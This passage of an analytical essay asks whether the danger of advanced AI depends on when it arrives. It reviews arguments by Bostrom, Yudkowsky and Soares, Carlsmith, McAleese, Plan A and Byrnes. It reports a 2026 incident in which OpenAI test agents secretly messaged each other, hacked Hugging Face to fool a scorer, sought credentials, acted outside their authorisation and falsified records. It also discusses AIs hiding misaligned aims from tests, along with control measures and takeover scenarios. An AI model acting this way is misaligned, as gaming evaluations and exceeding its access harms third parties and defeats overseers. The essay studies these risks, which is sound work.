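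The step from "this would be useful" to "the AI will do it" is less secure. More money would help with most people's plans, yet few people rob banks, because the police would probably catch them and there are easier ways to earn a living. Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that agents would seek power under a wide range of goals, but Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the leading theorems face five challenges. Defenders of the premise can reply that robbery is more attractive to someone the police cannot catch, and that a superintelligence might face so little risk that even a modest benefit would be worth it.

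The premise about training is the most empirical. Developers run an algorithm that adjusts billions of numbers until the language model performs well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can determine the model's goals by inspecting those numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares describe such systems as "grown, not crafted". They compare training to evolution, which selected for survival and reproduction but produced creatures that crave ice cream.

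Kraus points out that evolution had no engineer who could pause it, set clever tests and make changes, and no company that needed to sell a useful product and obey the law. AI could also help with alignment research, the study of how to give AI systems the aims their makers intend. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that being able to see a problem doesn't mean being able to fix it, and that an AI capable of solving alignment by itself would already be too dangerous to trust. Kraus finds it hard to rule out a system that is capable enough to contribute and still safe enough to use. Yudkowsky and Soares assume in their answer that AI becomes useful for this research and dangerous at the same time, which is the point in dispute.

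If training goes wrong, people might still catch the error. Yudkowsky and Soares think this unlikely, and compare a superintelligence to a space probe whose faults appear only after launch, when nobody can reach it. But developers can build AI in stages, testing each generation, using it to help make the next one safer, and setting cheap models to watch the powerful ones. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI weak enough to test safely is in a different situation from one strong enough to kill everyone, so methods that worked on the weak one may fail on the strong one. Kraus objects that they do not make clear why the two situations should be so sharply divided. A sudden jump in ability would explain the divide, whereas gradual improvement would give people many more chances to catch errors.

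Kraus also finds the book's fictional takeover implausible. In the story, a company has an AI that can solve the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most important open problem in mathematics, but does no real safety testing, and no government meaningfully regulates AI. He thinks job losses, scams and smaller disasters could easily have alarmed the public by the time such a system exists.

### Which premises time can change

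A premise depends on the date if it could be true of AI built in 2030 and false of AI built in 2060.

| Premise | True for 2030, false for 2060? |
|---|---|
| Superhuman AI is physically possible | No |
| Someone will build it | No, unless the claim has a deadline |
| Intelligence doesn't determine goals | No |
| Most goals give reasons to gather resources and resist shutdown | No, though better defences could make acting on those reasons a bad bet |
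| Training doesn't reliably produce the intended goals | Yes, if methods or understanding improve |
| People fail to correct the error in time | Yes, if testing, monitoring or regulation improves |

If Bostrom's two theses are true, they were true before anyone built a computer, and a disappointing model launch can't make them false. But they don't show on their own that AI is dangerous. A superintelligence with exactly the goals its makers intended would also gather resources and avoid shutdown where that served those goals, and its makers might not object. The argument also needs the premises about training and correction, either of which could become false. An advocate who cites orthogonality to argue that the danger doesn't depend on dates has chosen the premise for which this is easiest to show.

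More time might not help. Researchers could spend thirty years on alignment and learn little, or they could learn a great deal that companies ignore in their hurry. The premises about training and correction would then be as true in 2060 as in 2030, but only because of what happened in the intervening years.

### A claim about current techniques

Yudkowsky and Soares's central claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like the present understanding of AI. The title leaves out the condition about techniques and understanding, which refers to the present but names no year.

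"Current" presumably means current in 2025, when the book came out. If so, and if the claim is true, it will still be true in 2090 that building a superintelligence with 2025 methods would be fatal. But by then perhaps nobody would still use those methods, and the warning would matter less.

If AGI leads to superintelligence, the claim implies that the conditional risk, r(t), is close to 100% for as long as the proviso applies. It gives no figure for the years after that. The risk might stay near 100% for centuries if nobody learns enough, or fall steeply in 2045.

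Soares, who co-wrote the best-known undated warning about AI, appears to think the danger would fall if advanced AI arrived later. On the podcast Clearer Thinking he repeated the proviso and applied it to building superhuman AI "anytime soon". He had already gone further in writing. *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Soares, 2021) includes Carlsmith's question about how Soares's numbers would change if AGI arrived after 2070. According to the summary of his reply, Soares would then give humanity much better odds.

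The proviso also makes the claim harder to test. If a superintelligence built in 2045 turned out to be harmless, defenders could say that its makers had used better techniques or understood it better. The word "remotely" limits this defense, since a scaled-up descendant of today's language models would surely count as remotely like them. The claim would be easier to test if the proviso listed the discoveries that would be enough to lift the warning.

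On their website, Yudkowsky and Soares drop the proviso and write that "we know" smarter-than-human AI is lethally dangerous. The comparison with Szilard shows that a person can foresee a technology without knowing when it will arrive, but it doesn't support that much confidence. Szilard relied on physics that other scientists could check, and nobody has a comparable theory of how a superintelligence would behave. Kraus mainly criticizes the book for leaving three questions unsettled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually win, and what people will do before such an AI exists.

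### Carlsmith's six premises to 2070

Carlsmith's version of the argument has a date, 2070, that applies to every premise. He estimated the probability that misaligned, power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by then, giving each premise a probability assuming all the earlier ones were true. The systems he had in mind need not be AGI. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or hacking, and plan with a realistic understanding of what more power would let them do.

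| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage, such as $1 trillion worth | 65% |
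| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The six numbers multiply to 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounded to about 5% and called highly unstable. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%. He chose 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether the claims came true. He wrote that the main arguments don't require the systems to arrive in any particular period.

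Only the 65% figure is purely about when the systems arrive. If we assume that they do become feasible by 2070, the other five numbers multiply to 7.9%, which is roughly Carlsmith's conditional risk. If we instead halve the 65%, as someone disappointed by recent progress might, the total risk drops to 2.6%, but the conditional risk is still 7.9%.

Raising the 65% alone can't account for his later revision. Even certainty that the systems would be feasible by 2070 would have raised the total only to 7.9%, so to get above 10%, he must have raised at least one of the other five numbers too. Those five also depend on the deadline, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that he had come to think AI more dangerous in itself, though he may have.

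If the systems first became affordable in 2068, Carlsmith's estimate would cover only cases where companies deployed them, the systems started seeking power, and humanity lost control, all within about two years. A process that took ten years would fall outside the estimate, however badly it ended. If the systems arrived in 2035, the same events would have 35 years to unfold. His 40% for the loss of human power is therefore an average over early and late arrivals, and it would go up if he came to expect the systems sooner.

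An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. If the 65% is split equally between arrival before 2050 and arrival from 2050 to 2070, and the remaining premises multiply to 12% for early arrivals and 4% for late ones, the total is 5.2%, about the same as Carlsmith's. If progress then slows, so that early arrival has a probability of 10% and late arrival 22.5%, the chance of arrival by 2070 halves. The total falls to 2.1% instead of 2.6%, because a larger share of the arrivals now come too near the deadline for a catastrophe to follow in time. Late AI is assigned a lower percentage in this example only because it has less time to do harm before 2070, not because it is safer.

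The 7.9% figure leaves out catastrophes after 2070, so it is too low as an estimate of the risk from advanced AI whenever it arrives. It also depends on Carlsmith's views of the incentives and alignment methods that people will have between 2021 and 2070, and those views might be too pessimistic or too optimistic for 2100.

### Does multiplying make the risk look small?

Soares thought Carlsmith's total was much too low. He used a shorter, three-premise version of the argument from the report's appendix. He gave 85% to such systems being feasible by 2070, 95% to aligned ones being much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive, and 95% to the misaligned ones causing an existential catastrophe. These multiply to 77%, and he wrote that most of humanity's chance of survival came from having more time than he expected.

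If the feasibility premise is assumed to be true, Soares's estimate of the risk is about 90% and Carlsmith's is 7.9%. Their total risk estimates differ by a factor of about fifteen, but their probabilities of arrival, 85% and 65%, are fairly close, so almost all of their disagreement is about how dangerous the systems would be.

Soares objected partly to the method itself, warning of the "multi-stage fallacy", in which someone makes a conclusion look improbable by dividing the path to it into many steps. Six steps at 80% each multiply to 26%, and ten multiply to 11%, even though 80% may sound generous for any one step. The multiplication is correct, but the result can be too low because people are often reluctant to give any step 98%, even when that is warranted.

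They may also fail to fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened. To judge whether AI would then disempower humanity, Carlsmith's reader has to picture that companies have deployed power-seeking systems and that these have already done a trillion dollars of damage. That could push the estimate up, because the safeguards have failed, or down, because governments would be alarmed. Multiplying the probabilities also covers only one path to disaster. Soares thought, for example, that a company might deploy a misaligned system by accident, without ever finding it attractive to use.

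Carlsmith wrote the appendix partly to guard against this problem. His three-premise version also comes to about 5%, so the low total isn't merely a result of using six steps. This is a limited defence, because he chose both sets of numbers and would want them to agree. A better reason to keep the steps separate is that they show where people disagree. Because the steps omit some paths, 5% is best treated as an estimate for one kind of catastrophe, as Carlsmith presented it, and not as the whole risk from AI.

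### Evidence from the Hugging Face incident

Researchers can test some of the premises before anyone builds AGI. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test in which AI agents had to break into practice software and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. Some of the agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face instead. On 26 August, OpenAI released its own findings alongside an outside investigation by two people from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

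Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had worked out how to send one another messages, although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Most of the attackers seem to have been looking for information about an automated scorer so that they could fool it, rather than for the answers themselves. The agents had already found a way to work out the answer to any task, but they mistakenly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test, which gave them a reason to look for ways to cheat.

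The incident supports the premise about training, at least for these systems. OpenAI wanted agents that would complete the tasks within the rules, but the agents it got pursued a passing score by other means. Many wrote in their reasoning that the user's authorisation did not cover Hugging Face, but attacked it anyway.

Instrumental convergence also has some support. The investigators used AI tools to classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. Ninety-seven showed interest in the scorer, and 66 in obtaining shared infrastructure or login credentials, which are useful for many purposes. The prediction of self-preservation fits less well, because several agents ended their own runs early, or risked failing their own tasks, so that the others could learn something. Bostrom allowed for this in 2012, when he wrote that software able to copy itself need not care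 much about the survival of any particular copy. But if the theory is compatible with both self-preservation and self-sacrifice, observing either one gives it little support.

The evidence on whether people correct errors in time is mixed. Unusual activity by agents caused an outage at OpenAI on 4 July. The company investigated, paused some tests and replaced the affected system, then let the tests restart on 7 July. By 8 July agents were communicating again. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, but OpenAI later reported that agents kept compromising its own systems after that.

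The investigators did not examine how training had produced this behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They had to use AI tools that were often unreliable to read the enormous transcripts, and had no time to check the classification of motives carefully. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, added that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people, and that their efforts to falsify records were aimed at the scorer.

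Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, drew a much more alarming conclusion, writing for herself in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She compared the incident with agents' cheating on tests six months earlier, and wrote that it felt like more than half the distance from that cheating to a full AI takeover. She expected that within another six months leading agents would probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. A reader suggested a plainer explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and found that hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful. The two readings are similar because, on Bostrom's account, trying very hard at an ordinary task may be enough to make an agent dangerous, even without a sinister goal.

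The agents were a long way from superintelligence. Their aims mostly concerned a single test, the investigators reported no attempt to disempower humanity, and Hugging Face locked them out. The incident can't show whether a far more capable system would have lasting goals that conflict with people's, or whether anyone could stop it if it did. Carlsmith noted in 2021 that how much evidence present-day systems provide about future risks depends on when advanced AI arrives. If AGI arrives in 2029 and developers train it in much the same way, the behaviour of the July agents is a fairly direct warning. It would be much weaker evidence about an AGI built in 2070 by a method nobody has yet invented.

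## Time to prepare

The danger argument assumes that training doesn't reliably produce the intended goals and that nobody corrects the mistake in time. Ten more years of research and rule-making could make either premise false, which would make a later AGI safer and lower the conditional risk, r(t). This is the most direct way for the danger to depend on the date, and it is probably why Ladish was thankful for more time.

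Nobody has measured how much a year of preparation improves safety. A few people have guessed, and their guesses show what someone has to believe to think AGI would be safer if it arrived later.

### Risk that falls by a point a year

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), Stephen McAleese tried to work out which arrival date for superintelligence would give humanity the lowest total risk of an existential catastrophe. He noted that most earlier work had treated the date as something to predict rather than choose.

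McAleese relied on a distinction from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A state risk builds up for as long as the world stays vulnerable, because each year brings another small chance of, for example, a nuclear war or a large asteroid impact. A step risk comes with a particular event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence, and doesn't grow merely because the event is far off. After that event, either the catastrophe has happened or, McAleese assumed, an aligned superintelligence removes most of the other dangers. Delaying superintelligence therefore adds some state risk but may reduce the step risk.

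McAleese put the step risk at 50% if someone had built superintelligence in 2022, and guessed that each further year of alignment research would lower it by about one percentage point. That gives 40% in 2032 and 30% in 2042. For the state risks he used estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 per century, with similar figures for climate change and for other environmental damage. Asteroids, volcanoes and natural pandemics add very little. Together these risks come to about 0.003% a year, so a year's delay would remove roughly 300 times as much risk as it added. If there were no other dangers, McAleese concluded, people could put off superintelligence for a thousand years without accumulating much state risk. (At his rate they would accumulate about 3%.)

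His inputs are guesses, and he calls the main ones very uncertain. He chose 50% as a figure between 90%, which he thought the risk might be if nobody had done any alignment work, and 10%, Ord's estimate for this century assuming people make a serious effort. He supported the figure of one point a year with an estimate that alignment would take about fifty years to solve. But these are the same guess, because a 50% risk that disappears over fifty years falls by one point a year.

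McAleese thought rough numbers were good enough because the risks he was comparing differ by orders of magnitude. That is a fair defence for asteroids and nuclear war, since safety research would have to be 300 times less productive than he supposed for a year's delay to do more harm than good.

The assumption that progress would be linear is harder to defend. McAleese expected progress to slow as researchers made the easiest discoveries first, but he also expected more researchers to join and their work to become more relevant as superintelligence got closer. He guessed that these effects would roughly cancel out. He added that even if progress was uneven, its average rate would still be linear. That is true of any progress between two points in time, however uneven, so it doesn't help someone decide whether waiting another ten years is worthwhile.

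An equally simple assumption is that each year of work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk. If the share is 5%, a 50% risk falls by 2.5 percentage points in the first year and by a little less each year after that.

| Years of delay | Risk if it falls by one point a year | Risk if it falls by 5% of itself a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 40% | 30% |
| 20 | 30% | 18% |
| 30 | 20% | 11% |
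| 50 | 0% | 4% |

With the proportional decline, the first decade takes off 20 points and the fifth less than three. Someone who believes in the straight line has as good a reason to wait in year 45 as in year one, while someone who believes in the proportional decline should value the first few years of delay very highly and later years less and less.

### Why a year is not a fixed amount of preparation

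Both calculations use years as a measure of research. But the amount of useful research done in a year depends on how many people are working on the problem, what tools they have, and whether the systems they study resemble the one that will eventually be dangerous. A ten-year delay starting in 1990 would have done very little for AI safety, because hardly anyone was working on it and there was nothing like a modern language model to experiment on.

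*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) builds this point into a model. Phase 1 lasts until someone has an AGI they could deploy. Phase 2 is any time they then wait before deploying it. During Phase 1, researchers can develop theory and study weaker systems, but they don't know exactly which algorithms will produce AGI, so Bostrom expects only moderate progress. In Phase 2, they can examine the real system. They can run it in confinement, increase its abilities slowly while looking for failures, and use it to help with safety work. Bostrom calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall". He doesn't expect it to last, because researchers will try the most promising ideas first.

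| Phase | Length | Pace of safety progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1: before AGI is available | Until someone could deploy AGI | Moderate |
| 2a: AGI exists but its makers hold it back | Weeks to months | Very fast |
| 2b | About a year | Fast |
| 2c | Several years | Similar to Phase 1 |
| 2d | Indefinite | Very slow |

A year spent studying AGI before deployment could reduce risk more than a five-year delay in its arrival. In an example with invented numbers, the risk again starts at 50% and falls each year by 5% of its current level during Phase 1. If AGI arrives five years later than expected and its makers deploy it immediately, the risk on deployment is 39%. Suppose instead that AGI arrives on schedule and its makers study it for a year before deploying it. If the risk falls by 40% of its starting level during that year, the risk on deployment is 30%.

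Time to prepare depends only partly on when AGI arrives. If two companies both reached AGI in 2031, and one released it within a month while the other held it back until late 2032, the difference in risk between them might be larger than the difference between reaching AGI in 2031 and reaching it in 2036. A disappointing year for AI progress lengthens Phase 1, the period before AGI, when safety improves only slowly on Bostrom's account.

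The windfall is plausible. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, investigators learned what the agents were after mostly by reading what the agents had written, and it is hard to see how anyone could have predicted that they would look for a scorer. But studying a system helps only if its faults show up. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo said that a clever AI which understood its situation might notice that its aims differed from its makers' and hide the difference until it no longer needed to. Bostrom leaves this possibility out of his model of safety testing. He assumes that a system with an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe will fail any given test 80% of the time, but a system that could recognise a test might pass every one. If AGI were like that, its developers could become much more confident in the months after its arrival without anyone being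 safer.

The developers must also be willing to wait. Bostrom thinks a company with a clear lead could use some of it to take extra precautions, but that it is currently unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is a matter of months. Companies may be most afraid of being overtaken in the months when safety research would be most valuable.

Testing also makes it easy to misread the relation between date and danger. Suppose one AGI system has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and another has an 80% chance. The safer one passes its tests, and its makers release it at once. The other keeps failing, so its makers work on it for ten years, get the risk down to 40% and then release it. The later system is eight times as dangerous as the earlier one, even though the delay halved its risk. If developers respond to test results, a long delay can be a sign that a system was hard to make safe, and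 r(t) could slope upwards even though waiting made every delayed system safer.

### How long to wait is a separate question

Bostrom sums up his practical advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then be prepared to pause briefly before fully deploying it. Someone could accept everything he writes about the phases and still reject this advice, because it also depends on a judgement about whose interests count.

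In this paper Bostrom counts only people already alive. They have about 40 years left on average, and he assumes that a successful superintelligence could reduce their death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only options were to launch superintelligence now or never, launching it would lengthen their expected lives as long as the chance of it killing everybody was below 97%, since a 3% chance of living 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years. Waiting for a safer launch has a downside on this view, because about 170,000 people die every day.

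This value judgement changes how long it is best to wait, even when the estimate of how preparation reduces risk stays the same. For example, the risk might start at 50% and fall by 5% of itself each year. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, which leaves out the phases and counts every year of life equally, people would then maximise their life expectancy by waiting about nine years and launching with a 32% chance of killing everyone. Someone who wanted only to minimise the total chance of an existential catastrophe, with McAleese's 0.003% a year as the only other danger, would wait about 130 years. Bostrom notes that in 2003 he argued, from a viewpoint that includes future generations, that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made an existential catastrophe less likely.

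In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objected furiously, though he counts Bostrom among the thinkers who most influenced his own views on AI. He complained that Bostrom's paper leaves out future generations, whom many living people care about, and that it treats people's interests as mostly a matter of their own wellbeing. He suggested that an ordinary person offered the prospect of living to 1,000 would accept nowhere near a 95% risk of being killed by AI in 2030, and probably not even 1%. He also thought nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and pointed out that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

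Haggstrom also accused Bostrom of preparing an excuse, since Bostrom can always reply that he was only working out what one moral view implies. That charge is less convincing, because Bostrom announces the restriction in his subtitle, "Mundane Considerations for Existing People", and writes that his analysis doesn't on its own support any particular policy. The complaint about consent is much harder to answer, because a calculation of everyone's average interest doesn't give anyone the right to gamble with all their lives. But Haggstrom doesn't dispute Bostrom's account of when safety research would go fastest. He could accept all the phases and still conclude that developers should stay in Phase 2 for as long as it takes.

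### What Plan A would do with an extra decade

In July 2026 Kokotajlo and five colleagues published the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario they call Plan A and present as a recommendation, not a forecast. They rely on the same link between time and safety as Bostrom's paper, but use it to argue for a long delay. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without government action, but the United States and China make an agreement and can each verify that the other is keeping it, so superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead. Kokotajlo said in Axios' *First look* (2026) that delay gives society "more time to prepare and more time to solve the various problems".

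AI keeps advancing for part of the ten years in this plan, which Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, summarises in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the early 2030s companies keep training stronger systems, but inside monitored data centres and below a ceiling that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at roughly the level of the most able humans. Very many of these AIs then work on alignment for several years, and people let anyone go further only when they are confident of the results. So Plan A, like Bostrom's paper, puts its main pause at a point where researchers already have very capable systems to study. Bostrom's models with phases often give a pause of months or a few years, whereas Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A lets the pause continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved.

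The plan uses AIs of doubtful loyalty to solve the problem of AI loyalty, which sounds circular, so it relies at first on confinement instead of trust. The AIs run in guarded data centres whose outside connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries watch them and report anything suspicious to people. Because nobody is racing, companies have no reason to adopt forms of AI reasoning that people can't read. Researchers also deliberately make some misaligned AIs, under tight control, to see how they behave. Alexander says none of these measures would hold a true superintelligence. The plan only needs them to hold AIs about as able as the best humans, for long enough to get honest research from those AIs.

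In the interview, Kokotajlo gave several reasons why a few months would be too short. Some failures would stay hidden until it was too late, so developers couldn't just test a system, fix it and move on. They would probably have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart training with a different design. Safety measures may themselves take time, much as seat belts add to the price of a car. He also argued that a problem this deep obviously takes longer than three months. That is a fair appeal to experience, but it isn't a reason to prefer ten years to three years.

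He wasn't sure that ten years would be enough either. He thought a decade probably wouldn't be enough if only humans did the research. He hoped for a billion aligned AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, who might plausibly finish the job in a few years. Alexander writes of putting in tens of billions of researcher-years. A thousand human researchers working for the whole decade would supply 10,000 researcher-years. If the plan works, nearly all the preparation happens near the end of the decade, and the earlier years are mainly for making it possible by tracking down chips, securing data centres and training AIs that people can safely use. Losing five years would therefore remove nearly all the preparation if they came from the end of the decade, but very little if they came from the start.

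Besides leaving time for alignment, the plan would let more companies and countries catch up through its slower pace and open research, so that no single firm or president controlled the most powerful AI. Governments would also have longer to deal with mass unemployment. Thomas Larsen, who also worked on *AI 2027*, told Axios that the changes would come over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

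Kokotajlo still put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% if governments follow Plan A. Under current conditions, he thought it more likely than not that AIs would turn on people. The difference between these estimates doesn't measure the value of ten more years, because the outcomes are not quite the same and the plan adds inspections, open research and a more even spread of power as well as time. Ten more years of secretive racing would presumably be worth much less. Plan A gives itself, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening.

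### Delay that achieves nothing

A delay may still be wasted, because alignment may be so hard that ten more years make no difference, just as thirty extra years would not have given medieval doctors antibiotics. In Bostrom's model, if safety work makes almost no progress, waiting has no benefit, and the choice is between launching immediately and, if the risk is extreme, never launching.

Someone who thinks the problem is hard may still be unsure how hard it is, and that uncertainty is enough to make r(t) fall. Suppose the risk is 50% until researchers find a solution and zero afterwards, and the solution is equally likely to come in any of the next fifty years. Each year then has a one in fifty chance of removing the whole 50%, so the expected risk falls by one percentage point a year. This is exactly McAleese's line, even though only one of the fifty years actually reduces the risk. His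 numbers therefore require only a reasonable chance of finding the solution during the delay, not steady progress.

If the solution to alignment is certainly more than fifty years away, the risk r(t) is flat for the next fifty years, and a ten-year delay would only postpone the danger. People who think alignment is nearly impossible can therefore agree with people who think it is nearly solved that ten more years would make little difference to the risk.

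Extra time may also go unused. If AGI is late because research has hit a technical obstacle, investors and politicians may lose interest, and funding for safety research could disappear along with other AI funding. If AGI is late because governments agreed to slow down over safety, the same number of years would probably include far more safety work. Bostrom warns that even a deliberate pause can be wasted. Companies might spend it filling in compliance forms, or it might come so early that people decide it was pointless and refuse a later pause that would have helped. But he also allows that a failed campaign for a pause could still bring more money for safety research.

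Researchers may also develop methods that don't apply to the design that eventually produces AGI. McAleese thought that safety work becomes more valuable as superintelligence gets closer, partly because researchers can be more confident that they are studying the right techniques. Someone who adds ten years to the forecast should therefore expect less from research done today, as well as more from research still to come.

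### Delay that makes things worse

A delay could also raise the risk, because as computing gets cheaper, more organisations can afford to build dangerous AI. McAleese expected this to make racing worse and agreements harder to reach. Small laboratories may have no money for a safety team, and inspectors would find them harder to spot than a company with a huge data centre. In his worst case, anyone could make a superintelligence on a personal computer. Alexander sees the same problem for Plan A. Once a university could afford to train dangerous AI, no government could be sure that others weren't hiding the few machines needed, and the agreement depends on that assurance.

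International agreements also tend not to last. Alexander notes that the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia held for a few decades before collapsing, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The Plan A team estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing AI chips. A country that hid the remaining 1.5% might need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage from those chips, which is one reason the plan aims to finish within a decade or two. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* (2026) argues against a complete and permanent halt for the same two reasons, saying that the agreement would almost certainly break down within years or decades and that the danger from secret projects grows the longer it lasts. Kokotajlo adds that if an agreement failed after computing power had built up, the race would resume at a higher speed, so Plan A has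 countries destroy the data centres built since the deal.

War could make AI harder to handle even if it killed comparatively few people. McAleese thought that conflict between great powers, or even just worse relations, would make countries less able to cooperate on AI and more tempted to compete. If the next fifteen years are more peaceful than the fifteen after that, a later AGI would arrive in a world less able to handle it. Nobody can forecast this with much confidence, and relations could just as easily improve.

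Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other human-made dangers, many of them unforeseen, add up to about 8% this century, close to his 10% for AI. McAleese considered this the best argument for hurrying, because an aligned superintelligence could help people survive these dangers. Spread evenly over the century, however, 8% is about 0.08% a year, only a twelfth of the one percentage point by which he expected a year of alignment research to reduce the risk from AI. On the proportional curve, including these dangers cuts the wait that minimises total risk from about 130 years to about 65. McAleese preferred to slow down dangerous technologies, including AI, and speed up protective ones, but he admitted that this would take a great deal of coordination.

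This argument is about whether people should want a delay, and it does not change r(t). A pandemic that destroyed civilisation in 2045 would make AGI less likely to arrive in 2050, but would not make an AGI that did arrive then any more dangerous. Someone could therefore believe that r(t) falls steadily and still favour hurrying. More developers and worse international relations, by contrast, raise r(t) because they change who builds AGI and how carefully.

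Suppose ten years of research reduce the chance that any one superintelligence causes a catastrophe from 50% to 30%. If only one company can build a superintelligence at either date, the delay lowers r(t) by 20 percentage points. But if cheaper computers let a second company build one by the later date, and the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 51%, about the same as before the research. With three companies it is 66%, so everyone would have been safer if superintelligence had arrived ten years earlier. McAleese hopes that the first aligned superintelligence might protect the world from later, misaligned ones, which would reduce the risk, but only if the aligned one came first.

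r(t) falls only if researchers learn things that apply to the system eventually built, and its builders use them, faster than the technology spreads to careless or hostile people. It stays flat if the two effects cancel out or nothing relevant changes. It rises if the knowledge stalls or goes unused while more people become able to build AGI, or while the governments that might have restrained them stop cooperating. It could easily do more than one of these in turn. For example, it might fall for fifteen years while a few large companies study increasingly capable systems, then rise once a university laboratory can afford to build one.

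## Which method produces AGI

A delay could change the danger even if nobody used the extra years to prepare. If AGI arrives soon, its makers will probably have built it by training today's language models further, because they will have had little time to develop anything else. If it arrives late, language models are more likely to have stalled and another design to have succeeded. If some of these families of methods, which researchers call paradigms, are more dangerous than others, then the date AGI arrives is evidence of how dangerous it will be.

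### From the date to the method

Suppose AGI is built from a language model in 90% of the scenarios where it arrives early and 30% of those where it arrives late. Suppose also that AGI built from a language model has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and any other AGI has a 40% chance. The risk of catastrophe is then 22% if AGI arrives early (0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 40%) and 34% if it arrives late (0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 40%). If AGI built from a language model instead has the 40% chance and any other AGI the 20% chance, the risk is 38% for early AGI and 26% for late AGI.

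In this example, whose numbers are all invented, whether late AGI is more dangerous depends entirely on which design is riskier. Language models' share is 60 percentage points lower in the late world than in the early one, and the designs' risks differ by 20 points, so the overall risk moves up or down by 12 points (60% of 20). If either difference were zero, the likely design would give no reason to expect late AGI to be more or less dangerous than early AGI.

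A change of design can also hide the benefits of preparation. If researchers had cut both risks by a quarter by the later date, to 15% and 30%, late AGI would still have a risk of 25.5%, compared with 22% for early AGI. The overall risk would rise even though each design had become safer, because the riskier design would be much more common.

People who know which method produces AGI can ignore the date when they estimate the risk. In the first example, an AGI built from a language model in 2045 has a 20% risk, not 34%.

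### Byrnes and LeCun on the next design

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, thinks the AI design that comes after language models will be more dangerous. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he predicted that language models would never reach superintelligence, whatever extra training or tools companies gave them. He instead expects "brain-like AGI", probably in 5 to 25 years. It would use the same learning methods that let people invent language and science from scratch. His standard for AGI is high. For example, an AGI should be able to found a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue with no human help.

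Byrnes cites the human brain as proof that a more powerful method exists. The brain's design fits in a fairly small genome and changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, yet the same brain invented farming and rockets. This is good evidence that another method exists, but weaker evidence that anyone will find it before companies turn language models into AGI, a point Byrnes chose not to argue in the post.

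His sequel, *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025), explains why he thinks such a system would be more dangerous than a language model. A language model first learns to predict human writing and then writes what it predicts, so it copies people's behaviour directly from examples. People imitate less automatically, and someone who sees a person they despise take up skateboarding becomes less likely to try it. In another of Byrnes's examples, an onlooker with no social instincts watches a man queue for ice cream. The onlooker would learn that queueing leads to ice cream, but would not want to join in unless he already wanted some, and would feel no concern for the man. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to learn about people in this detached way, to get its aims from reinforcement learning (training by reward), and to manipulate people whenever that helps.

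Byrnes thinks most people are kinder than this because the brain rewards compassion and fitting in. He guesses that the genome achieves this with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code. Programmers could in principle write similar code for an AGI, but nobody knows what to write, and much of his research aims to find out. He is almost certain that a brain-like AGI would scheme against people unless someone makes such a discovery.

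The new design might also need little computing power. Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train an AGI of about human ability, and that tens of thousands of groups around the world could then train a superintelligence. Plan A's chip inspectors could do little to stop them. He also worries that campaigns against language models help people working on rival designs, who can present their work as the safe alternative. A ban on huge data centres might therefore lead to a later and more dangerous AGI instead of an early one made from language models.

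Yann LeCun agrees with Byrnes about language models but not about what would replace them. In an April lecture at Brown University, he called the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). He wants to build world models, systems that learn from video and other data to predict how an action would change their surroundings. A machine with such a model can compare the predicted results of many sequences of actions and choose the one that best achieves an objective.

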